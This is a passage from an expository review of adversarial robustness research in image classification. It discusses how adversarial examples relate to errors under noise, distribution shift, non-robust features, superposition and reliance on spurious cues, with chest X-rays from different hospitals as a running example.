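This shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values n grows. For CIFAR-10 and perturbations up to ten times as long, 2,000 tries would then succeed on at most 0.02% of images, but the networks failed on 40.57%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack missed errors that were closer. It would not have to miss by much, because a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate at that length if the nearest errors were about 1.6 times closer than the ones the attack found. So the experiment neither confirms nor necessarily contradicts Ford and colleagues' finding that the boundaries are nearly flat.

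Together, the two papers suggest that frequent errors in moderate noise are a strong sign that adversarial examples lie nearby, but that a lack of such errors is very weak evidence that they don't. Ford and colleagues used errors in noise to check several published defences that other researchers had already broken. None of the defences improved accuracy in noise, so this easy test would have raised doubts about them earlier.

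### An attack as the worst shift within a small distance

Gaussian noise is only one distribution shift. Distributionally robust optimisation covers many at once by training a classifier to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in some set around the training distribution. For the right choice of set, this is equivalent to training against an attacker.

The set needs a measure of distance between distributions. Imagine turning one collection of images into another by moving each image to a new position, with its label unchanged. There are usually many ways to pair the old images with the new ones. The transport distance W∞ is the length of the longest single move, under the pairing that keeps this longest move as short as possible. If P is the original distribution, then

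E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ]

On the left, an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image separately, and we average the resulting loss. On the right, someone picks the worst whole distribution Q within distance ε, and we compute the ordinary average loss on it. The proof has two short steps:

1. The attacker's altered images themselves form a distribution, and none of them has moved farther than ε. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the left.
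2. In any permitted Q, every image has moved at most ε from an original with the same label. Its loss can't exceed the worst loss within ε of that original, so the right-hand side is no larger than the left.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) requires the loss to be continuous or to take only finitely many values. A loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer qualifies. With that loss, the identity means that robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any distribution within ε, or the limit that such accuracies approach if there is no lowest one. Definitions need some care here because, as Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, published definitions of adversarial risk differ subtly and not all are rigorous.

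The equality depends on limiting how far any single image can move. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that if the limit applies to the average move instead, the worst distribution does at least as much damage as an attacker who treats each image separately. With ten images and an average limit of 0.1, one vulnerable image could move by 1 while the other nine stay unchanged. In their experiments on MNIST, they changed the type of average so that long moves counted more and more heavily. The distances then clustered around the common limit, as expected if the two problems become the same.

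Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also use an average, but replace the budget with a price γ on movement. Changing a label costs an infinite amount, so only images move. For each training image x, the task is then to find the altered image x′ that maximises

L(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x′, x)

where c is the cost of the move. With a smooth loss and a high enough price, this expression has a single peak that a computer can find efficiently, and Sinha and colleagues can then certify an upper limit on the loss under shifts of a given average size. But a high price also makes the attacker weak. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the same trade-off: as the price rises, the altered images move back towards the originals and the adversarial loss approaches the ordinary training loss.

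### Scanners, hospitals and patients

The identity makes the first reading of the claim precise. An attack with small perturbations is the worst distribution shift within ε. But many of the shifts that trouble medical classifiers lie outside that range. Prevalence shift is excluded because labels stay fixed, so the proportion of diseased patients cannot change. A new corner marker is excluded because each image can change only a little, which also rules out a drawn-on chest drain. Zech and colleagues varied the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital, and changing each image by eight brightness levels cannot imitate that either.

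Failure on a new scanner also doesn't imply that small adversarial perturbations exist. Suppose that all healthy X-rays in a training set have the same average brightness, that all diseased ones have an average 40 levels higher, and that a classifier learns the shortcut of comparing average brightness with a threshold halfway between. If a new machine made every image 25 levels brighter, the classifier would call every healthy patient diseased. But an attacker who may change each pixel by at most eight levels couldn't fool it on any image from the original machine, because the average would change by at most eight levels and the threshold is 20 levels away.

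The half-space formula still holds for this classifier. Random noise largely cancels out in the average, so the error rate under noise is practically zero and the predicted distance to the boundary is large. Noise is informative about this distance because it spreads evenly over all directions, and only a tiny part of it points at the boundary. A new scanner changes images in a few particular ways, and one of them may point straight at the boundary. In that case, we can conclude from the failure only that there is an error at a distance equal to the size of the scanner's change, not that there is a closer one.

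Ford and colleagues' closest test of a change of equipment was accidental. A network trained on noisy ImageNet images classified 57% of very noisy test images correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% on the public version of the same test, whose files were JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference. This real acquisition shift drastically reduced accuracy, although nobody computed it to fool the network. However, the images were already full of noise, and the isoperimetric theorem implies that such images tend to lie close to errors. A clean X-ray may tolerate compression much better. For blur, fog and other corruptions, the link with adversarial robustness was less regular.

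A classifier with 80% robust accuracy is at least 80% accurate on every shifted distribution within the attack's size limit. This is a useful guarantee for a new hospital if its scanner changes images by no more than that limit. Low robust accuracy is much less informative about how the classifier will perform there. In Sutton and colleagues' experiment, networks that failed under attack on 90% of images almost never failed under random changes twice as large as the attack.

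Neither argument supports the causal reading by itself. The identity holds for every classifier that meets the conditions on the loss, including one that uses only signs of disease, so it cannot explain why one classifier is easier to attack than another. Errors in noise and adversarial examples both exist because the boundary passes close to the image. The errors don't produce the adversarial examples, although Ford and colleagues' title calls adversarial examples a consequence of errors in noise. The same values of μ and d could arise whether the network relies on a spurious cue or on a genuine sign of disease.

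## What else could cause adversarial examples?

The noise argument does not explain why a classifier's boundary passes so close to ordinary images. Shortcuts are one possible reason. Researchers have also proposed explanations based on the training images, the way a network stores what it has learned, or the shape of the region it assigns to each class. If one of these is right, a classifier could be open to attack even if it used no shortcut and was never used at a new hospital.

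### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, they use two averages over the data:

- f is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0;
- f is robustly useful if E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

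Suppose every pixel value in a 32 by 32 colour photograph is on average 0.01 above middle grey in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single value reveals very little about the class. But averaging all 3,072 values reduces the noise to 0.0036, so the average falls on the correct side of grey for 99.7% of images. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift the average by three times its typical distance from grey and reverse the answer practically every time.

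In the earlier brightness-shortcut example, the classes were 40 levels apart, and an attack of this size failed. Here they are about five levels apart. Whether a cue is non-robust therefore depends on how strong it is compared with the perturbation.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, this classifier weights each direction by the class difference along it divided by the variance along it. A direction in which images hardly vary can therefore get a large weight even if the classes differ very little along it, and an attacker needs only a small change in that direction to change the prediction. Adversarial training keeps the same means but has the same effect as increasing the variance in every direction,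 which reduces the weight of these low-variance directions.

### Two experiments with altered training images

To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and kept the training method ordinary. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, against perturbations of L2 length up to 0.5, so that the last layer before its output should contain mostly robust features.
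2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until that layer gave nearly the same values as for x.
3. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. They had chosen the starting image without regard to this label, so whatever remained of it should not help to predict the label.
4. They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

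As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

| Training method and images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

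The network trained on robustified images was far more robust than the ordinary one, even though its training included no attacks. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of this gap to distribution shift, since the network was more robust on new robustified images than on ordinary test images.

In the other experiment, they left only the non-robust features linked to the label:

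1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (the next class on the list).
3. They used PGD to find a perturbation of L2 length up to 0.5 that made the network answer with the target class.
4. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

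The new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The result with fixed targets is stronger evidence, although the accuracy is lower. Every aeroplane in that training set is labelled "automobile", so a network that learned the visible shapes would call the aeroplanes in the test set automobiles. With random targets, the perturbations might have shifted some robust features slightly towards the target class. In a comment on the work, Gabriel Goh found that this shift could account for a small part of the accuracy.

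The perturbations thus contain patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training images. A classifier that uses these patterns is vulnerable even without distribution shift between training and test data. But the experiment does not show that the patterns are genuine properties of aeroplanes or dogs, because the CIFAR-10 test images share any peculiarities of the training images. If the photographs of one class were sharper than the rest, for example, a trace of that sharpness could be a useful, non-robust and spurious feature.

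### How a hospital marker differs

A hospital marker can mislead a classifier when it is used at another hospital, while a non-robust feature can mislead it at the same hospital if an attacker alters the image. Whether a marker is also non-robust depends on the threat model. A white metal token on a dark background stays visible if the attacker can change each pixel by at most eight levels. But if the attacker is instead given an L2 limit equal to the L2 norm of an eight-level change to every pixel, they could use all of the allowed change to blacken the token, which might be enough to erase a small one.

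Spurious and non-robust features may overlap in faint cues, such as the differences in sharpness and contrast that Zhang and colleagues studied. Researchers could measure this overlap by training a network on relabelled X-rays from one hospital, then testing it on ordinary X-rays from that hospital and a second one. If the network detected disease only in images from the first hospital, the non-robust features it had learned would be largely specific to that hospital. The experiments described here used everyday photographs or artificial data, so they don't answer this question for medical images.

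### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples do not contain useful features. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows how to construct ones that come from the flaws of a particular classifier rather than from properties of the data. Ilyas and colleagues say that these perturbations do not transfer to other networks and that nobody can train a good classifier on them. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep classifiers vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

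Another objection is that the new network in the relabelling experiment might simply have copied the old one, because all its training labels agree with the old network's answers. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They add that agreement with the old network cannot be sufficient, since Nakkiran's images had it too and the experiment failed with them.

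Whether a perturbation transfers to other networks may therefore indicate whether it uses patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained in the ordinary way, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images. Five designs are a small sample, but we would expect this result if networks share non-robust features.

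### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, ask whether useful non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset, which would make them spurious, or to small parts of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. On an X-ray, a short piece of the faint line at the edge of a pneumothorax might be comparable.

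Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images, then tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only separate artefacts should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained with random targets got 21% to 23% right on test sets made with four adversarially trained networks. The network trained with fixed targets got only 11% to 14%, but robust features count against the correct answer in that version. On the nine groups of ImageNet animals, where guessing gives about 11%, the network trained with fixed targets got 22% to 24%.

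Some non-robust features therefore seem to be entangled with robust ones, in that both respond to the same meaningful patterns. The experiment does not show what share of non-robust features are entangled in this way. Springer and colleagues' networks also learned less from relabelled CIFAR-10 images than those of Ilyas and colleagues, scoring 46.8% and 21.9% on ordinary test images instead of 63.3% and 43.7%. The size of the effect must therefore depend on details of the training. Still, entanglement is a problem for the causal reading of the claim, because removing every artefact from a dataset would leave these features, which belong to the object itself.

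### Superposition

A network might also be vulnerable because of how it stores features. A layer with m units describes each image by a list of m numbers, h. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1 in this m-dimensional space, present with some strength aᵢ. Up to m directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the network stores more than m features, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap. Reading the strength of feature j from the layer then gives

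vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The sum is called interference. It is usually small, since most features are absent from any one image, and the network can learn to ignore small values. But an attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 changes the reading by 1, as much as raising feature j from 0 to 1.

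Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Such networks store more features when each one appears less often, so they could control superposition by changing how often the features appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, though it dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

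Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network and they could not measure it either. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and found smaller reconstruction errors for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but a layer might also be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did, as the theory predicts, but a simpler one-step attack hardly raised the number.

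#### Vulnerability without spurious correlates

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which a computer can check whether a perturbation changes the correct answer. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A small linear network has to pass the evidence for k classes through a layer of m units. They prove that the most effective perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

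Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W holds the weights from the inputs to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

When the layer had as many units as there were classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at each attack size, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With fewer units, attacks succeeded even when all the inputs were drawn independently, which left no spurious correlates in the data. Shortcuts therefore can't cause all adversarial examples.

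The task also offers another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In image classifiers, the effect was clearest in networks with unusually few dimensions for their classes. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes it was not aimed at. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit networks classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared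 with 89.3% for the ten-unit ones. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar effect when a strong penalty on large weights made them use only a few dimensions. So interference between classes in the last layer explains rather little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes, though interference in earlier layers might explain more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

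#### Fewer features or less interference?

Adversarial training might reduce superposition simply because it makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this with artificial networks like those of Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 input features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones stood in for non-robust features. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. An ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

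This is a fairly easy case, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the network had to reconstruct its inputs, not classify them. There were no labels for a feature to predict, so the weak features match only part of the definition by Ilyas and colleagues. But Elimadi's result suggests that the reduction in superposition in ResNet-18 may instead be a by-product of dropping non-robust features, not the reason the network became more robust.

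### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the samples still look like noise to a person.

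They estimate the dimension of this set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure equals 20 if the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others. With 3,072 pixel values per image, it was about 3,060 for the network and about 10 for natural images of one class. A method based on the distances between neighbouring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

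A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to almost any image, so an attacker should need only a small change to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues support this with a calculation for an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The calculation therefore shows how dimension affects distance but does not by itself account for adversarial examples.

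#### The test on 18 networks

The theory predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking of robust models. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In some classes with especially low dimensions, samples from robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Networks with lower-dimensional manifolds were also farther from random noise, and the pattern held for ImageNet networks too.

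The comparison is a correlation, and nearly all the networks had been built to resist attack, so their training could have changed both robustness and dimension. The measurements of dimension and distance also partly depend on each other. When noise has to be adjusted only slightly to reach the set, the samples keep most of its variation in every direction, which raises the participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since their confidence on correctly classified test images is typically 60% to 70%. Salvatore and colleagues report that sampling failed for two combinations of network and class.

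The figure for natural images is an imperfect measure of human perception, because CIFAR-10 contains only a small part of the set of images that a person would confidently call a cat. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with noise on every pixel, so that set also extends in every direction.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a classifier cannot be robust without a lower dimension, but the earlier brightness classifier seems to be a counterexample. The region it labels as disease extends in every direction, yet small perturbations do not make it misclassify images from its training hospital. Low dimension might still be necessary for harder tasks, such as recognising animals.

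#### On and off the data manifold

Natural images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images, often called the data manifold. According to one common account, a classifier works well on this manifold but fails just beside it, where it had no training images. An adversarial example would then be a fairly literal distribution shift, since the attacker moves the image out of the region the training data covered. This can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues note that other researchers have also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to move images off the manifold, since natural images do not activate features in the combinations that such attacks need.

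### Where the predictions conflict

The off-manifold and non-robust-feature accounts predict different results for the relabelling experiment. If perturbations only moved images into regions where a network's answers are arbitrary, a new network trained on the perturbed images could not learn to classify ordinary ones. New networks did learn this from standard PGD perturbations, but not from Nakkiran's, so both mechanisms probably exist.

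A larger network should be less vulnerable if superposition is the main cause, provided that it uses the extra capacity to separate its features. If the main cause is non-robust features in the data, extra capacity should make little difference, because those features are just as useful to a larger network for classifying images. The task designed by Stevinson and colleagues can't be used to test which prediction is right, since its data contain no non-robust features of that kind. The experiment with robustified images can't either, because removing features from the data also leaves the network fewer features to store. A clear test would need a way to reduce superposition in a real image classifier while keeping its training images the same.

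The results on dimension are harder to reconcile with non-robust features. If adversarial training only stopped a classifier from responding to certain patterns, changing those patterns would no longer affect its output, so the region it assigns to a class should extend in at least as many directions as before. Salvatore and colleagues found that these regions have lower dimension in robust networks, which suggests that an image must also meet more conditions before these networks confidently assign it to a class. Adversarial training may therefore do more than remove non-robust features.

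## Do shortcut reliance and adversarial vulnerability rise and fall together?

On the causal reading, a classifier that relies less on shortcuts should be harder to attack. Researchers can also test the link in reverse, by training a network to resist attacks and checking whether it relies less on shortcuts. This test is weaker, because the training might block attacks without reducing reliance on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that such training often increases reliance on shortcuts. There is no obvious reason to expect this increase if the causal reading is right.

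### Why adversarial training can favour a spurious cue

Moayeri and colleagues begin with a linear model, which predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of the input features. Y depends only on the core features, but the spurious features are correlated with them. Ordinary training on enough data gives the spurious features no weight, because they add no information about Y once the core features are known. An attacker may then change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here θ denotes the model's weights, and e denotes its error on one example without an attack.

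1. The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.
2. The attacker shifts it in the direction that makes the error worse, so the error grows from |e| to |e| + ε‖θ‖_q.
3. Squaring this and averaging over Gaussian data gives the adversarial loss

σ² + 2√(2/π) · σ · ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error. Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error in exchange for a smaller norm of the weights, and the attack determines which norm counts. Suppose a spurious feature almost duplicates a core feature. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each:

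| Limit on the attack | What counts in the weights | Core feature only | Weight shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Straight-line length | 1 | 0.71 |
| L∞ (largest change) | Sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

Under an L1 or L2 limit, sharing the weight forces the attacker to spread a fixed budget over two features. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so sharing the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the sum of the weights falls to ⅓.

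Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. As the attack budget grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under L1 and L2 limits. Under an L∞ limit, it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. They then randomly changed how the spurious features were related to the core ones, as might happen at a new hospital. The adversarially trained model given all the features was consistently more sensitive to this shift than one given only the core features.

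The model treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which suits a corner marker better than a contrast difference across the whole lung. The result also depends on the data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier, perturbed its training data to mislead it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data without the spurious correlation.

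L2 perturbations did not reliably improve the second classifier's accuracy. L∞ perturbations improved it when the correlation was moderate, and could also help when the correlation was very strong if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. When the spurious feature separated them better and the correlation was strong, both kinds of perturbation could do harm. Standard adversarial training gave a similar pattern. All the data were artificial, but if the result carries over to X-rays, Zech and colleagues' pooled data would probably be an unfavourable case, since a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly and pneumonia much less well.

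### Backgrounds in photographs

Moayeri and colleagues also compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each trained against either L2 or L∞ attacks at one of five strengths. In most of the tests, the spurious correlate was the photograph's background.

One test pasted objects onto backgrounds taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture chosen at random, regardless of class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on the background. This difference was larger than in the ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks and five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared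 with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Another test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks.

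Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background. L2 training reduced the networks' sensitivity to object noise relative to background noise. L∞ training did the same in a task with ten classes, but not in the full ImageNet task with 1,000. They suggest that a background cue has a smaller scale when there are many similar classes, because a small change in the cue is then enough to indicate a different class. That would fit their linear model, but they did not measure the scale of the cues. In some tests of a wider network, L∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which their theory does not explain.

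The robust networks were also less accurate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56.1% for the one trained against the strongest L2 attacks. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work that found less reliance on backgrounds in more accurate models, so some of the extra reliance might be typical of less accurate models in general. *Corner Cases* also cites evidence that reliance on spurious cues depends more on the training data than on the training method.

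### A planted cue that makes attacks harder

The most direct challenge to the causal reading is an experiment in which Moayeri and colleagues added a shortcut and measured the effect on attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25. In the version with the strongest correlation between tint and class, 95% of the images in five classes were tinted red and 5% green, with the proportions reversed for the other five classes. In the weakest version, the tint was unrelated to the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version using standard training, then attacked it on test images with the same correlation as its training images.

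A stronger correlation raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, but accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much. Results were similar when brightness replaced colour. They were also similar with natural backgrounds, where networks fine-tuned and tested on images with informative backgrounds were harder to attack than those fine-tuned and tested on images with random ones.

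Like the brightness shortcut in the earlier example, the tint is too large for a small perturbation to reverse. A red tint raises the red values by about 64 levels relative to the green ones, and an attacker limited to eight levels per value can reduce that difference by only 16, so the tint still indicates the same five classes. A network that relies on the tint is therefore hard to push into the other five, and the attacker probably has to make it choose one of the four wrong classes that share the image's tint.

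The same network would presumably do badly on images with the tints reversed. So relying on a large, conspicuous cue can make a classifier more robust to small perturbations and less robust to distribution shift. A white laterality token on a dark X-ray could have this effect. The experiment does not rule out that fainter cues make networks easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the cues they studied may differ from those that other researchers blame for adversarial examples.

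### Cues in a handful of training images

The tint and the backgrounds appeared throughout the training data, but Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied much rarer cues. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, trained a network on the full set of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and then added the pattern to test images. When the pattern was strong and made of random pixels, marking one to three training images was enough to noticeably raise the network's probability for that class on many test images. Patterns spread over the whole image were generally easier to learn than small marks in a corner.

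Natural cues could have the same effect. In nine trials with ordinary photographs, the training set included ten images of one class in a setting that was otherwise absent, such as grass or dim light. In five of the trials, these images made the network assign significantly more of the other objects in that setting to that class. A hospital that contributed only a few X-rays, all from patients with the disease, might create a similar cue. An internal test could easily miss it, since the planted patterns hardly changed accuracy on unmarked images.

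Yang and colleagues weakened the planted cues by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped. At suitable strengths, both methods preserved most of the ordinary accuracy but did not remove the cues completely. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise also makes networks moderately more robust to small perturbations, so the same treatment can reduce both problems. This is only indirect evidence of a link, because the two results come from different networks, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of adding the whole pattern, not of a small computed perturbation. Noise training could also reduce both problems without one causing the other.

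In the linear analysis, adversarial training also penalises large weights, but it increases reliance on spurious features. That analysis probably differs from these results because of how common the cue is. A penalty on the L2 norm favours spreading weight over several features if each helps to predict many training images. A background that matches the label in 95% of the images does this. Giving a large weight to a pattern in only three images out of 50,000 barely reduces the average error, so the added penalty outweighs the benefit.

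### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training with noise on a standard set of artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The first seven rows give accuracy averaged over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
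| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training and training with noise both improved average accuracy and helped greatly with noise, but they made the networks much worse on fog and reduced contrast. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this decline. Between the mildest and most severe contrast changes, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for the ordinary network, 31 for the adversarially trained one and 71 for the noise-trained one. On ImageNet, training with noise also lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change, from 9.7% to 2.8%.

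A likely reason is that a network trained against perturbations learns to ignore small differences in brightness, and lowering the contrast, as fog also does, makes every difference smaller. Suppose two classes differ by 40 brightness levels. If the contrast falls to a fifth, they differ by eight levels, which is the size of change the network has learned to ignore.

This matters for X-rays because contrast varies between machines. Adversarial training could help a network cope with a noisier or blurrier detector but make it less reliable on a machine with lower contrast. However, the differences between real machines may be much smaller than the most severe corruption. At the mildest level of contrast change, the adversarially trained network got 86.7% right and the ordinary one got 94.7%.

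### From artificial changes to new photographs

Accuracy on artificially altered images helps predict other failures only if robustness to those alterations carries over to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They compared the networks' accuracy on artificially altered images, including PGD attacks, with their accuracy on unaltered photographs from other sources.

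More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so Taori and colleagues first worked out what to expect from accuracy alone. They fitted a trend β to 78 networks trained without any special robustness method. A network's effective robustness is then

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

A positive ρ means the network does better under the shift than an ordinary network of the same accuracy would. Its accuracy under the shift can still be lower than that of an ordinary network of the same design, because robustness training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

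On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Resistance to attacks was therefore practically useless for predicting how well a network would handle this shift. However, ImageNetV2 is a poor test of shortcuts. It follows the original collection procedure, so objects probably appear against much the same backgrounds, and a network that relied on backgrounds might not be at much of a disadvantage. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts, with some exceptions.

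Video was the clearest exception. Taori and colleagues took a frame that a network should recognise and looked for the network's worst result on neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Young and colleagues' repeated photographs of the same skin lesion involve a similar shift, so adversarial training might make diagnoses more consistent between photographs but less accurate.

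Another exception was a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, on which one adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Paintings often lack the fine texture of photographs, so a network that has learned to ignore small details may classify them more accurately.

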